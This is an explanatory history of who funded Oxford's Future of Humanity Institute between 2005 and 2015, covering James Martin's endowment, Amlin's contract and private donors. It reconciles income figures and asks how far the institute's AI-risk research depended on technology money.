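# Private benefactors of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, 2005 to 2015

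## The institute, and what it means to depend on a funder

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at the University of Oxford from 2005 to 2024. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it and directed it throughout. Its researchers came from philosophy, mathematics, computer science and economics, and they studied the long-term future of humanity, including what might cut it short. FHI did some of the earliest academic work on the dangers of highly capable artificial intelligence, and Bostrom wrote his book *Superintelligence* (2014) there. In its first ten years, most of its money came from a research school that the computing author James Martin had endowed at Oxford. Most of the rest came from private donors and the insurance company Amlin.

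The university initially set FHI up for three years. Anders Sandberg, one of its first researchers, wrote *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) as the institute closed, and warns that this history is neither unbiased nor complete. He finds it surprising that the institute started at all, since academic funders prefer research with prestige, a track record, a clear target and a home discipline, and FHI began with none of these.

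FHI was tied to two parts of the university, the Oxford Martin School and the Faculty of Philosophy. The school, then called the James Martin 21st Century School, supplied the founding money. The Institute for the Future, a Californian forecasting group, reported that the school planned to have a small central office with changeable research institutes around it, and FHI was one of those institutes. The school's *The Future of Humanity Institute* dates the end of its direct funding to 2012. In its closing statement, FHI described the Faculty of Philosophy as its organisational home. According to Sandberg, academics from outside the institute sat on its appointment panels, its researchers felt pressed to write papers that other academics would recognise as scholarship, and senior people from disciplines other than philosophy were nearly impossible to hire. Some of the outside pressure on FHI's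 research therefore came from people who did not fund it. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

Sandberg remembers money being short in the early years, when the institute had three salaried researchers besides the director. By November 2012 the full-time research team had grown to seven, its largest size until then, according to the institute's manager, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whose figure John Maxwell reported in the LessWrong post *Room for more funding at the Future of Humanity Institute*. In *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014*, Beckstead (2014) counted twelve staff: nine researchers, two project managers and an administrator. That count includes the Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology, which Bostrom also directed and which had shared FHI's rooms since 2011, so part of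 the growth came from the arrival of a second programme.

The Future of Humanity Institute's research also shifted towards AI. On its first web page, in 2005, FHI listed four research programmes, two of them about enhancing human abilities, and mentioned AI once, beside molecular manufacturing, as an example of a radical technology. Its first major project ran from 2006 to 2008 with European Union money and dealt with the ethics of enhancement. FHI also did more work on catastrophic risk, including a conference and an edited book in 2008 in which AI was one danger among many. Sandberg dates the turn to AI to January 2011, when FHI held its first conference explicitly on the topic. By then, Bostrom had found that one chapter of his planned book on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential) was growing into a book of its own. Elsewhere in the same history, Sandberg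 calls AI a major focus "since the earliest days", which is consistent with the 2011 date if he means interest rather than output. He explains that FHI's members had discussed the danger for years, but that it "wasn't yet a core part of our academic research". Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*, a secondary chronology, puts the change at the same point.

Who paid for FHI's turn to AI risk matters because some critics hold that concern about AI catastrophe was a product of the technology industry. FHI is a good test case because its AI-risk work (research, conferences and advice on the dangers of highly capable AI) began before today's large AI companies had money to spend on it, and in most cases before they existed. When Demis Hassabis spoke at the January 2011 conference, DeepMind, which he had co-founded, was new. OpenAI did not start until December 2015. If industry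 money shaped the field at this stage, it probably did so through technology-investor money (gifts from people who grew rich by founding or backing technology companies) and commercial money (payments by a company for research under an agreement). Either kind of funding would bear on how independent a reader should consider FHI's support for the arguments about AI, but neither would show that those arguments were wrong.

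### How a research group gets its money

A university can usually pay its permanent lecturers out of fees and general funds. A group like FHI gets little of that money and has to raise most of its salaries from outside the university, for a few years at a time.

Much of this money comes as grants. A foundation, a research council or a body such as the European Union pays for a project that the researchers have proposed, for a fixed term, and expects the promised results. The researchers may have other plans too. Sandberg recalls that on the enhancement project FHI aimed to produce the required "deliverables" while also making room for the questions its members cared about. A donor can restrict a gift to an agreed purpose, such as one person's fellowship, or leave it unrestricted for the institute to spend as it likes. A company contract is more like a grant, except that the problem is usually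 one the company itself has. Amlin had this kind of agreement with FHI for work on systemic risk. The University of Oxford's *Predicting and Understanding Risks to Our Future Life*, a case study for the national assessment of research, puts its value at £900,000.

FHI had little unrestricted money to cover its costs if its restricted grants ran out. Ó hÉigeartaigh told Beckstead that in April 2014 FHI had a budget of about £700,000 a year and received over 80% of its funding through two large projects. One was to end in August 2015 and the other in April 2016, with no guaranteed grant income after that. The project ending in 2015 paid for Bostrom's salary, the conferences, the visitors and the website. FHI held about £100,000 in reserves and general-purpose funds. That would have paid for one researcher for less than two years, at around £55,000 a year for salary, pension, national insurance,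 rent and bare essentials, or around £77,000 with travel, workshops and a share of the managers' time.

FHI needed that reserve because grants seldom follow one another without a break. If one ends in June and the next begins in January, the institute has to pay the researcher in between or lose them. Ó hÉigeartaigh said that such gaps came up quite often and that FHI had recently run its reserves down to cover two people. Maxwell's post, written during an earlier gap, reported that in November 2012 FHI was using "non-assigned" funding to pay both Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong, who had been hired the year before to work on AI safety, until grants for them came through.

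Restrictions also affected the choice of subject. Commenting on Maxwell's post, Armstrong admitted that he knew little about the financial side, but said that more money would let FHI hire people, lengthen contracts and free staff from grant applications and requirements, which would "probably mean an increased AI-risk focus". In a 2011 online discussion that Sandberg quotes, Bostrom wrote that without enough private money "we have to chase academic funding pots", and that some of the resulting work was less relevant to the problems he thought important. Both men were writing for possible donors and had a reason to stress the value of unrestricted money. But Sandberg drew much the same lesson in 2024, when there was no longer an institute to raise money for, concluding that long-term and less restricted funding is worth more than big funding.

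### Four tests of dependence

To say that FHI's AI-risk work depended on some funder could mean at least four things, and the evidence for each is different.

Dependence is easiest to measure as the funder's share of FHI's total income over the period. This share shows how exposed the institute as a whole was to losing that funder, but it doesn't distinguish money for the study of insurance models from money for the study of AI.

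A second test is to count the researcher-years of AI work that each funder paid for. A fellow who spends half of her time on AI for two years has done one researcher-year of AI work, which is credited to whoever paid her salary. Counting time works better than counting pounds because the same work can cost very different amounts. A professor costs more than a junior fellow, and Oxford charged research councils a higher full cost for each post, which FHI could usually get waived when the money was philanthropic. Credit is harder to assign when a salary came out of a general pool, as Armstrong's did in late 2012, because it has to be spread over everyone who had paid into the pool. Counting research posts also misses cross-subsidies through core staff, the managers and assistants whose work supports every researcher whatever the project. In 2014 FHI had two managers, half an administrator and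 half a personal assistant to serve sixteen researchers, associates and regular collaborators. If a contract for another project paid for one of these staff, it would have helped the AI researchers as well.

Neither figure shows whether the work would have happened without the money, which is the third test. A funder may have paid for an entire project that another would have funded. Ó hÉigeartaigh told Beckstead that around the autumn of 2012 FHI had advertised a position, found four highly qualified applicants it wanted to hire, and could afford only one. It hired another a year later, and a different project took a third within a couple of months. At that time FHI was short of money rather than people, so losing a funder would probably have meant losing a researcher, though in some cases only for a year or to another employer. With a sudden £2 million, he thought, finding people would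 have become the harder part. The answer also depends on what counts as "the work". Bostrom had written about when computers might be powerful enough for human-level AI in a 1997 paper, eight years before FHI existed. He might well have gone on thinking about AI without an institute, but it is much less clear that anyone would have paid several other people to do so.

The fourth test is whether the funder influenced what the researchers studied or what they concluded. Nearly all restricted money affects what people study, since that is the point of restricting it, and in 2014 Ó hÉigeartaigh said that most of FHI's researchers worked under "fairly substantial constraints from institutional funders". He named Bostrom and Daniel Dewey, a fellow working on AI, as the two who could follow their own judgement almost entirely. Influence over conclusions would be more serious and is harder to detect.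 A funder need not ask for anything if he pays for the work of a researcher who already agrees with him, so a lack of instructions in the record is weak evidence that he had no influence.

Different tests of how much an institute depends on a funder can give very different results, as an invented example shows. Suppose that an institute has an income of £1 million over two years. An insurer pays £600,000 for a study of flood models, a foundation gives £280,000 for work in ethics, and a software millionaire gives £120,000 for a single fellow, the only person at the institute who works on AI. The insurer has provided 60% of the income, but the millionaire's 12% pays for the only AI post.

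If another university had offered the fellow the same work on the same terms, the millionaire would still score 100% on AI posts, but the work would have gone ahead without him. He would also score low on influence if he never discussed the work with the fellow and had no part in choosing her. If he had picked her because she shared his fears about AI, he would score higher on influence for the same money. If instead the fellow had no other offer, and the insurer's flood contract paid for the manager who kept the institute running, the institute would have closed without that contract and the fellow would have lost her post. The AI work would then have depended on the insurer's money, even though none of it was for AI.

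## Adding up the income

Estimating a funder's share of FHI's income requires a total, and Sandberg lists the sums to add up in a footnote to his history. By his account, James Martin provided £1.3 million through the Oxford Martin School between 2006 and 2012, as a multi-year grant with extensions. In 2011 FHI secured another £1.2 million from the School for 2012 to 2014, through the Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology (FutureTech), and a private donor added £225,000. Amlin paid £0.9 million between 2013 and 2016. A small number of private individuals gave £760,000 before 2016.

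According to Sandberg, 60% of the institute's income from 2005 to 2016 came from the Martin School, 20% from Amlin and 20% from private donors. He doesn't say whether the £760,000 includes the £225,000, so there are two possible totals.

| Source | £225,000 counted separately | Share | £225,000 inside the £760,000 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martin School, including FutureTech | £2.5m | 57% | £2.5m | 60% |
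| Amlin | £0.9m | 20.5% | £0.9m | 22% |
| Private donors | £0.985m | 22.5% | £0.76m | 18% |
| Total | £4.385m | 100% | £4.16m | 100% |

Both columns give 60%, 20% and 20% when rounded to the nearest ten. The rounded shares would be the same if Sandberg counted the £225,000 as FutureTech money and credited it to the School, which would make the unrounded shares 62%, 21% and 17%. His percentages therefore can't show where the donation belongs. The School provided well over half of the money however the £225,000 is treated, but the private donors' share changes by about a quarter. On the table's figures, Amlin and the private donors together provided between 40% and 43% of the total. Even if every private donor had made a fortune in technology, commercial and technology-investor money could not have exceeded that share.

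Whether to include FutureTech makes a larger difference. It should be counted because Bostrom ran it together with FHI, and it was very probably the project that paid for his salary and FHI's conferences in 2014. Sandberg and Beckstead both treat the two as one institute. On paper, however, FutureTech was a separate programme of the School, and its researchers included Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, who wrote a well-known study of how many jobs computers might take over. Leaving out FutureTech and the £225,000 supplement, and counting the £760,000 in full, would reduce the total to £2.96 million. The School's share would fall to 44%, while Amlin's would rise to 30% and the private donors' to 26%, so more than half of the money would be commercial or private.

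The figures also include some money that Amlin paid in 2016. If the company paid at an even rate until April of that year, about £100,000 of the £0.9 million came after 2015, and excluding it lowers Amlin's share by about two percentage points.

### Grants missing from the split

Sandberg's percentages add up to 100 without any money from the European Union, a research council or a grant-making foundation, although his own history shows that FHI received some such money. He gives no amount for ENHANCE, the European enhancement project of 2006 to 2008. Even a total for the project would not show FHI's share, because Oxford was one of several sites and FHI split the Oxford work with the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics.

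The Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research, also supported FHI's work on population ethics, the study of how to value futures with different numbers of people in them. FHI had recently won this grant when Beckstead interviewed Ó hÉigeartaigh in April 2014. It was to pay for the philosopher Toby Ord, for part of the philosopher Hilary Greaves's time, and for a new researcher. FHI estimated that a researcher cost £55,000 to £77,000 a year, so two full-time posts would have cost £110,000 to £154,000 a year. Little of that can have been spent before 2015, since Timelines Wiki dates the project's web address to October 2014 and the arrival of one of its researchers, Simon Beard, to 2015. At the time of the interview, a smaller joint application to the Arts and Humanities Research Council was in its final round. If it succeeded, it would cover a fraction of Sandberg's salary and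 half the cost of a postdoctoral researcher for a year.

Leaving out these grants overstates the share of every funder in the table. If the missing public and foundation money came to £500,000, an illustrative figure, adding it to the larger total would reduce the School's share from 57% to 51%, Amlin's from 20.5% to 18% and the private donors' from 22.5% to 20%. The School would still have given more than two and a half times as much as either of the others. Including the grants therefore makes FHI as a whole look somewhat less dependent on commercial and private money. It has little bearing on how the AI work was funded, since neither ENHANCE nor the population ethics grant was for AI research.

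Some evidence suggests that the missing amount was modest. In 2008–09 and 2013–14, two years with fairly detailed figures, FHI described its income as coming almost entirely from the School, Amlin and private donors, and did not mention European or research council money. But both years fall after ENHANCE and before the Leverhulme project got going, and FHI could have received shorter grants between them. Bostrom complained in 2011 about chasing academic funds, and in 2012 FHI was waiting for grants to cover Armstrong and Sandberg, which would be odd if it never won any.

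The 2015 grants need separate treatment because they were large. According to Sandberg, FHI researchers received $1.8 million in the first grant round of the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with risks from technology, and the European Research Council awarded another €2 million. Together these came to about £2.6 million at the exchange rates of the time, well over half of everything in the table. Counting them by the date of the award would cut the Martin School's share to a little over a third. But FHI learned of the awards in July and September 2015 and spent most of the money later, so they can't have paid for the AI work done before that year. The split is best read as covering the institute's older funders up to 2016, not everything FHI had won by then.

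### Two years in closer view

Income varied widely around the ten-year averages. The best evidence for the early period is in the comments on Sotala (2011), *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010*, a LessWrong post comparing FHI with the Singularity Institute, an American non-profit working on AI risk. One commenter quoted FHI's annual report for the year to September 2009, in which FHI attributed about half of its budget to the School and about half to "a few visionary philanthropists". FHI had received £161,308 from one unnamed philanthropist, £13,435 and £9,392 from two more, £46,072 from the Bright Horizons Foundation and £780 in other gifts.

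These donations add up to almost exactly £231,000. The commenter doubled that to get a budget of about £462,000, or $711,000 at his exchange rate, and Sotala used the dollar figure in his comparison. The estimate is reasonable, but donations received in one year may pay for the next. Spread evenly over 2006 to 2012, the School's £1.3 million comes to £186,000 a year, which would suggest a budget nearer £420,000.

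On either figure, FHI relied more heavily on private donors in 2008–09 than Sandberg's 20% suggests. One person gave more than a third of that year's budget, a gift equal to about a fifth of all the private money in his £760,000. If this donor had stopped giving, FHI would have been in serious trouble. But FHI had hardly begun to publish on AI in those years, so the high private share of its income does not in itself show that private donors funded a high share of AI research.

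Commenters also found figures in FHI's first achievements report. The institute's budget was £203,665 in the year to November 2006 and £263,113 in the year after. One commenter noticed that FHI had apparently spent only £135,815 in the second year and wondered where the rest had gone, although he thought he might be misreading the table. Others found this hard to reconcile with FHI's statement that it would hire more people if it could. The lower figure was probably spending to date, since Timelines Wiki dates the report to 18 July 2007, four months before the budget year ended. Eight months of an evenly spent budget would still have been about £175,000, so FHI may have been underspending a little.

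Ó hÉigeartaigh gave Beckstead figures for the later period. Two large projects with industry and academic funders supplied over 80% of the £700,000 budget, or more than £560,000. That left less than £140,000 for private donors. The only large one was Alexander Tamas, who paid for Daniel Dewey's fellowship, and there were several small ones. The two projects must have been FutureTech and the work for Amlin, the only funders of that size in Sandberg's footnote for those years.

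However, Sandberg's dates don't fit well with Ó hÉigeartaigh's budget. If the School paid £1.2 million over the three years from 2012 to 2014, FutureTech brought in £400,000 a year. FHI and Amlin announced their collaboration on 30 May 2013, according to Timelines Wiki. If it lasted until April 2016, when the later of the two projects was due to end, Amlin paid about £310,000 a year. Together these come to about £710,000 a year, more than FHI's whole budget even without Dewey's fellowship.

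The income figures fit the budget much better if the FutureTech money lasted for four years, from the programme's launch in September 2011 to August 2015, when the other large project was due to end. FutureTech would then have brought in £300,000 a year. The two projects together would come to about £610,000, or 87% of the budget, and the remaining £90,000 is about right for one fellow and some small gifts.

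A four-year grant would also explain a contradiction in the Oxford Martin School's statements. The School's page about FHI gives 2012 as the end of its direct funding, but *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018), its news item about a later gift, gives 2015. The founding grant would have ended in 2012 and FutureTech in 2015. Bostrom's *Curriculum Vitae* is evidence against this, because it lists him as director of FutureTech only until 2014. But the programme may have continued for some months after his directorship ended, while it spent the last of its money.

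If this reconstruction is right, Amlin and the School were each paying for a little over 40% of FHI in 2013–14, the year Bostrom was finishing *Superintelligence*. Amlin, an insurance company, provided 20% of FHI's income over the decade, all of it in less than three years. During that time FHI depended on Amlin as much as on the School.

FHI's £100,000 in reserves and general funds would have covered about seven weeks of the 2014 budget, and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted about £50,000 more.

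### What a researcher cost

Dividing these sums by the cost of a researcher shows how many researchers they could fund. *PostDoc with Nick Bostrom at Oxford* (2009), a post on the machine ethics blog Moral Machines, carried an FHI advertisement for a two-year research fellowship paying between £28,839 and £38,757 a year. Pay had risen somewhat by 2014, but most of the difference between these salaries and Ó hÉigeartaigh's basic figure of £55,000 comes from costs other than salary, including a university charge of £8,000 for infrastructure.

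A few years earlier, Carl Shulman, a researcher whom commenters on Sotala's post cited, had estimated that a two-year postdoctoral post would cost about $200,000. At the exchange rate used in that discussion, this is £65,000 a year, roughly the middle of Ó hÉigeartaigh's range.

These costs allow a rough check on Sandberg's total. If FHI had four researchers a year, including Bostrom, from 2006 to 2011, seven in 2012 and nine a year from 2013 to 2015, that makes 58 researcher-years. The total in the table is then between £72,000 and £76,000 per researcher-year, close to the top of the 2014 range. Since salaries were lower at the start and FHI sometimes had fewer than four researchers, Sandberg's sums look large enough to have paid for the staff FHI is known to have had. A missing funder on the scale of Amlin is therefore unlikely, but the check is much too rough to rule out one that gave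 £200,000 or £300,000.

### How reliable the figures are

Almost every figure here comes from someone who worked at FHI. Sandberg wrote his history with help from former colleagues and cites no accounts for the sums in his footnote. The University of Oxford's case study gives the same value for the Amlin agreement, which is some support, although the university may have got the figure from FHI. Sandberg had no obvious reason to distort the amounts. The mismatch over FutureTech and the missing public grants look more like mistakes made when working from memory or a summary, and such mistakes affect dates and small grants more than the ranking of the main funders.

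Beckstead was a research fellow at FHI when he interviewed its manager, Ó hÉigeartaigh. Beckstead discloses this and warns that he was likely to be biased towards asking easy questions. The interview was also about how much more money FHI could use, so Ó hÉigeartaigh had a reason to dwell on what the institute lacked. These are good reasons to be cautious about his account of the researchers FHI couldn't afford to hire. They matter less for the size of the budget or when the projects ended, because a serious donor could easily have caught a wrong answer.

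Ó hÉigeartaigh explained that the institutional funders had asked FHI not to keep its progress reports online, but that individuals could have them on request. He didn't give the funders' reasons, though a company may not want to make its research plans public. Without the reports online, outsiders have to take FHI's word for how it used money from its two largest sources in 2014.

The public record is thinnest for the most important years, 2011 to 2015, when FutureTech, Amlin and the first researchers hired to work on AI safety arrived. Timelines Wiki lists an achievements report for 2005 to 2007, an annual report for 2008–09 and another achievements report for 2008 to 2010, but its compiler found none for 2011 to 2015 apart from a brief overview of 2014. Ó hÉigeartaigh told Maxwell in November 2012 that he planned to release a new report within a few months, according to Maxwell's *Room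 for more funding at the Future of Humanity Institute*.

Charity filings don't fill the gap either, because FHI was part of the university and had no charity of its own in these years. The Future of Humanity Foundation, which existed partly to support it, dates only from November 2020, according to Open Charities' *Future Of Humanity Foundation*. Oxford's internal ledgers would show when the School's payments stopped and whether the £225,000 is part of the £760,000. Until someone checks them, the best estimate is that the School gave between 50% and 60% of the income, with the lower end allowing for public grants, and that Amlin gave about a fifth and the private donors together another fifth.

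### The list on Wikipedia

The Martin School provided nearly three times as much as Amlin before 2016, but Wikipedia's article on FHI, which Surf Wiki reproduces, does not list it among the institute's largest research funders. The five it does list are the Leverhulme Trust, the Future of Life Institute, the European Research Council, Amlin and Elon Musk.

Wikipedia says the largest funders "included" these five, so there may have been others, and an editor may have thought of the School as FHI's home and taken "research funders" to mean those who paid for particular projects. Even so, the list is a poor guide to the years before 2015. The European Research Council and the Future of Life Institute made their awards in 2015, and Musk was the main source of the money that the Future of Life Institute gave out. By the end of 2014, the Leverhulme grant had barely started, and Amlin, an insurer,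 was the only one of the five that had paid for much of FHI's research. The list could therefore mislead readers into thinking that Musk was one of FHI's chief backers while Bostrom was writing *Superintelligence*.

The list does not fit the institute's later years either. It also omits Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker that became FHI's most important funder with grants of £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, though much of the second was never spent. The five names fit best around 2015 and 2016, after the School's money had run out and before Open Philanthropy's large grants began.

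## James Martin and the Oxford Martin School

James Martin (1933–2013), a British writer and lecturer on computing, founded the School that provided most of FHI's early money. He grew up in Ashby-de-la-Zouch, Leicestershire, as the only child of a clerical worker, and studied physics at Keble College, Oxford, on a scholarship. In 1959 he joined IBM, where he worked on some of the first systems that let airlines handle reservations by computer as they came in. In the mid-1960s he moved to IBM's in-house university in New York and began teaching the company's staff and customers.

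### Books, seminars and software companies

In *James Martin obituary*, the computing historian Campbell-Kelly (2013) attributes Martin's fortune to textbooks, executive seminars and an IT consultancy. Martin published his first textbook in 1965 and more than 60 with the same publisher over the next twenty years. IBM did not normally let employees keep royalties but made an exception for him. According to the Oxford Martin School's death notice, *Dr James Martin, 1933* (2013), he was the best-selling author of books on computing for 25 years.

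In 1977, Martin took a year off from IBM and discovered that executives would pay well to hear about computers. He earned a million dollars that year from writing and lecturing, according to *Dr James Martin* (Williamson, 2013). He then left IBM, settled in Bermuda and gave seminars around the world for the next 25 years.

He also founded companies, including Database Design Inc., which he started in Michigan in 1979, according to a company history reproduced in LittleSis' *Knowledgeware / Database Design Inc. and James Martin have/had a generic relationship*, part of a database of business connections. The firm, later renamed KnowledgeWare, sold tools that helped programmers design business software and then generated much of the code. In 1989 IBM bought 8.7% of it for $10.5 million, which valued the company at about $120 million. Sterling Software took it over in 1994.

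In 1981 Martin set up James Martin Associates, a London firm that sold consultancy and a method for designing large computer systems. The Dutch computing magazine Computable reports that Texas Instruments took over the firm's European business in 1990. The American business continued under other names, finally as Headstrong, until the outsourcing company Genpact bought it in 2011.

None of these accounts gives the size of Martin's shareholdings or what he received for them, so we don't know how much of his wealth came from each source. At the 1977 rate, 25 years of writing and lecturing would have brought in $25 million, and he gave Oxford six times that. Either his fees must have risen a great deal, or his companies and investments supplied much of the money.

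### What he wanted from Oxford

According to Campbell-Kelly, Martin began to worry about the future of humankind around 1990, and first acted on this concern by founding a centre in California to study nuclear proliferation. The Los Angeles Times' *James Martin dies at 79* (2013) traces the Oxford project to a lecture he gave in Hong Kong on 12 September 2001. He had rewritten the talk to address the previous day's attacks, but the first question from the audience was about an IBM operating system. Martin later said this made him realise he should turn from the details of technology to human survival. The two accounts are compatible if the lecture gave him a reason to act on an older concern.

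Martin thought universities were badly organised to study the world's problems. He told an interviewer in 2011 that these problems needed research across disciplines and that universities were doing almost none. *Dr James Martin*, the Oxford Martin School's official biography of him, lists as one of his main worries that people with deep but narrow skills were losing the ability to think about larger questions. When the School opened, he spoke of risks that "could threaten the future of humanity itself", according to *New Oxford research centre to tackle the world's greatest problems*, a notice from CORDIS, the European Union's research news service. Bostrom had been writing about such risks.

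The School's announced subjects included climate change, inequality, population growth, food shortages, epidemics and war, but not AI. The closest was "rapid technological change". According to an earlier profile quoted in Computable, AI's failure up to then was Martin's greatest disappointment, and he predicted that it would be reborn under another name. He was complaining that AI had not worked as promised, which is a different concern from Bostrom's.

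### The size of the gift

Published figures for Martin's founding gift range from £60 million to over £70 million, mainly because he gave it in dollars. In August 2005, *Oxford tackles the future* (Guinnessy, 2005) reported a donation of £60 million, or $100 million. The pound then fell sharply in the financial crisis, so the same $100 million came to £71 million when the environmental news service edie converted it in March 2009. A year later the pound had recovered a little, and the gift would have been worth £66 million at the exchange rate in *Oxford University matched funding appeal raises $100m in a year*, a Philanthropy Impact article about a later appeal for the School. The student newspaper Cherwell gave a similar figure, £65 million, after Martin's death.

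The School gives the figure as $100 million, which is the safest one to use. At the mid-2005 rate of about $1.80 to the pound, that was worth some £55 million, so even £60 million is somewhat high. Later writers who date a gift of "over £70 million" to 2005 have probably combined the original date with the 2009 exchange rate. A further $50 million followed in 2009 and 2010, bringing the total to the $150 million given in several obituaries.

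### An endowed school with short grants

The School was to keep Martin's endowment invested and spend only the return. According to CORDIS, this would provide £3 million a year indefinitely, which is about 5% of £60 million. The School spent this income on a director, a small staff, about ten fellows and research institutes. It funded nearly all the institutes for three years at a time, based on project outlines with defined objectives.

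The capital was therefore permanent, but FHI received a grant for only its first three years and then had to win extensions. Between 2006 and 2012 the School paid FHI £1.3 million, or £186,000 a year on average. To produce that income itself, FHI would have needed an endowment of about £3.7 million, invested at the same 5%. With that endowment, it could have kept two or three researchers permanently and been much less exposed to gaps between grants.

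The £1.3 million averaged about £186,000 a year over seven years, or about 6% of the School's annual income of £3 million. FHI's share of the money for institutes was higher, because the same income also paid for the staff and fellows. The £1.3 million was also equal to about 2% of Martin's founding gift, but that figure understates FHI's size within the School because it compares seven years of spending with capital that the School meant to keep.

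### How Bostrom won the grant

The fullest account is in *The Anti-Catastrophe League* by the journalist Ough (2025), who interviewed Bostrom and several of his colleagues. By 2003 Bostrom was a postdoctoral fellow in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy and had come across Martin. Julian Savulescu, another Oxford philosopher interested in human enhancement, told him that Martin planned to fund research on the future. Bostrom then made his case to the university's development office, which deals with large donors.

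FHI's staff told a story in which the university seated Bostrom next to Martin at a dinner for its biggest donors. Bostrom talked about existential risk and the improvement of human beings, and an FHI veteran told Ough that Martin was "blown away". Ough calls the story lore in both his magazine article, *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, and his later book. In the book he adds that Bostrom does not remember which dinner happened when and insists that there was no single turning point. Bostrom therefore seems to have attended such dinners, but no participant has confirmed that one of them was decisive, and Martin has since died.

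There is better evidence for Martin's later enthusiasm for FHI. Sandberg, who saw it himself, remembers Martin speaking up for the institute when he visited Oxford and taking a special interest in its research. But Sandberg started his job in January 2006, after the School had made its first grant, so he can't have witnessed how Bostrom obtained it. Martin also put Bostrom in a documentary that Ough dates to 2006, which is evidence that he thought well of Bostrom by then but doesn't show what happened in 2004 or 2005.

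The public record establishes that Martin made his gift in 2005 and that the School funded FHI from the start. The School's 2015 news item *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* describes FHI as one of its first research programmes. Savulescu's tip and the approach to the development office are plausible but depend on memories two decades old. Bostrom may have both impressed Martin in person and submitted a project outline, since he would have had to complete the paperwork even with an enthusiastic donor.

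### The matching round of 2009 and 2010

In March 2009 Martin offered the School another $50 million if other donors gave the same amount within a year. Each donor had to give at least $1 million. Research groups found donors and applied to the School, and Martin matched the donations for the projects the School chose. The School met the target, though many people had thought the financial crisis a bad time to raise money.

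Newman (2010) reported in *Future-proofing costs, but Oxford can cover it* that 30 donors had taken part, including charities, companies and the financiers George Soros and Adrian Beecroft. The School received more than 35 applications and chose 19 projects, on subjects from vaccine design to tidal power. The projects shared $100 million, an average of $5.3 million each.

The James Martin 21st Century School's *Special edition summer newsletter 2010* (2010) is strong evidence that FutureTech, which followed in 2011, was not funded through this round. In it the School marked fifteen institutes and programmes as new and described newly funded projects at four existing ones. Those add up to the nineteen, and neither FutureTech nor any project at FHI is among them. The School's £1.2 million for FutureTech more likely came from the income on the original endowment. Over four years that would have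 taken £300,000 a year, a tenth of the £3 million.

The private donor's £225,000 doesn't look like matched money either. It was well below the $1 million minimum, worth about £650,000 in 2010, and the School contributed more than five times as much rather than an equal amount. Sandberg calls the donation "supplementary".

Some doubt remains because £1.2 million was worth a little under $2 million in 2011, close to the smallest total a matched project could have received. If the School had added FutureTech to the scheme late, half of the £1.2 million might have come from an outside donor whom Sandberg does not mention. But there is no direct evidence for this, and by then the School had already used all of Martin's $50 million to match other gifts.

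Nobody has publicly named the person who gave the £225,000, which paid for about 16% of the programme. Sandberg leaves the donor anonymous, and the Oxford Martin School's page on FutureTech, *The Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology*, mentions only the School's own grant.

### FutureTech's purpose and dates

FutureTech had a broad brief. Sandberg says its mission was to study long-range technological change and its effects on society. On its website, the School says the programme looked thirty to fifty years ahead and combined detailed work on particular technologies, "such as machine superintelligence", with broader work on others, including surveillance and synthetic biology. The publications listed there include *Superintelligence* and studies of patents, brands and American cities.

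The School wrote or revised this page after Bostrom's book became a bestseller, and may have given AI more prominence than the original proposal did. In the summer of 2010, a year before the programme began, the School's newsletter described FHI's work as the study of catastrophic risks, human enhancement and the methods needed to think about them, and did not mention AI. By December 2015 its director, Ian Goldin, was calling the School "an early supporter" of research into the long-term impacts of AI, according to the University of Oxford's *Spreading the word about 'existential threat'*. The School did support that research early, but by backing Bostrom's wider interests before AI was the main one.

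On the same page, the School dates FutureTech's grant from 2011 to 2015, which supports the four-year length suggested by FHI's budget figures. The School's 2012 date therefore refers only to the founding grant. Sandberg's dates of 2012 to 2014 also fit if the programme ran from September 2011 to August 2015, since he or whoever supplied the figures may have counted only full calendar years.

### Whether to count it as technology money

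Martin's gift counts as technology-investor money if the term is read literally. He founded two software and consulting businesses, and another LittleSis entry, *James Martin and Computer Aided Software Engineering (CASE) have/had a generic relationship*, lists him as having significant stakes in at least four makers of programming tools. Even his books and seminars sold because companies were buying computers. There is good reason to include him when asking whether FHI would have existed without fortunes made in computing.

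Counting Martin as a technology or commercial donor changes the result more than any other choice of category. Amlin and the private donors together account for at most 43% of the income that Sandberg lists. If the School's money also counts as technology or commercial money, the upper limit rises to 100%.

The main reason to leave Martin out is that he had no visible stake in AI. His companies sold consultancy and programming tools to large organisations. According to published accounts, the closest any of them came to AI was software that generated code. KnowledgeWare had been gone for eleven years when he made his gift to Oxford. Critics who suspect the technology industry of promoting fears about AI usually mean people who might profit from making the technology seem powerful, or from rules that hold back their competitors. Martin was in his seventies and living on a private island, and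 it is hard to see how he could have profited in either way.

The School Martin endowed also studied ageing, migration, infectious disease and the oceans. The two grants to FHI and FutureTech totalled £2.5 million, equal to about 4% of his founding gift. If he had wanted to promote one view of AI, he could have done so for less money.

In addition, a university school awarded the grants, and academics do not usually attribute a Leverhulme Trust grant to Lord Leverhulme's soap fortune. The comparison is less convincing for FHI's founding grant, however. Leverhulme's trust was created by his will, while Martin was alive and took a close interest in his School. He may well have had a say in choosing the first institutes, since they were chosen before the School's first director, Goldin, took up his post in September 2006, nearly a year after FHI began.

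The FutureTech grant looks much more like an ordinary academic award than the first grant does. By 2011 Goldin had led the School for five years, and it had just selected projects from a large field of applicants. Martin died in June 2013, a year before *Superintelligence* came out and two years before the grant ended, and the School continued to pay it. How the School came to approve FutureTech is not public, so Martin may have encouraged that grant too.

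The School's money is best classed separately, as computing wealth that a university institution distributed for general research. It should count as technology money only when the question is how Martin made his fortune. His gift is evidence against the narrower claim that people with a stake in AI paid for FHI's warnings about it. The £225,000 supplement should be considered separately because its donor gave specifically to FutureTech, and AI may have been the reason.

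## Technology investors and other private donors

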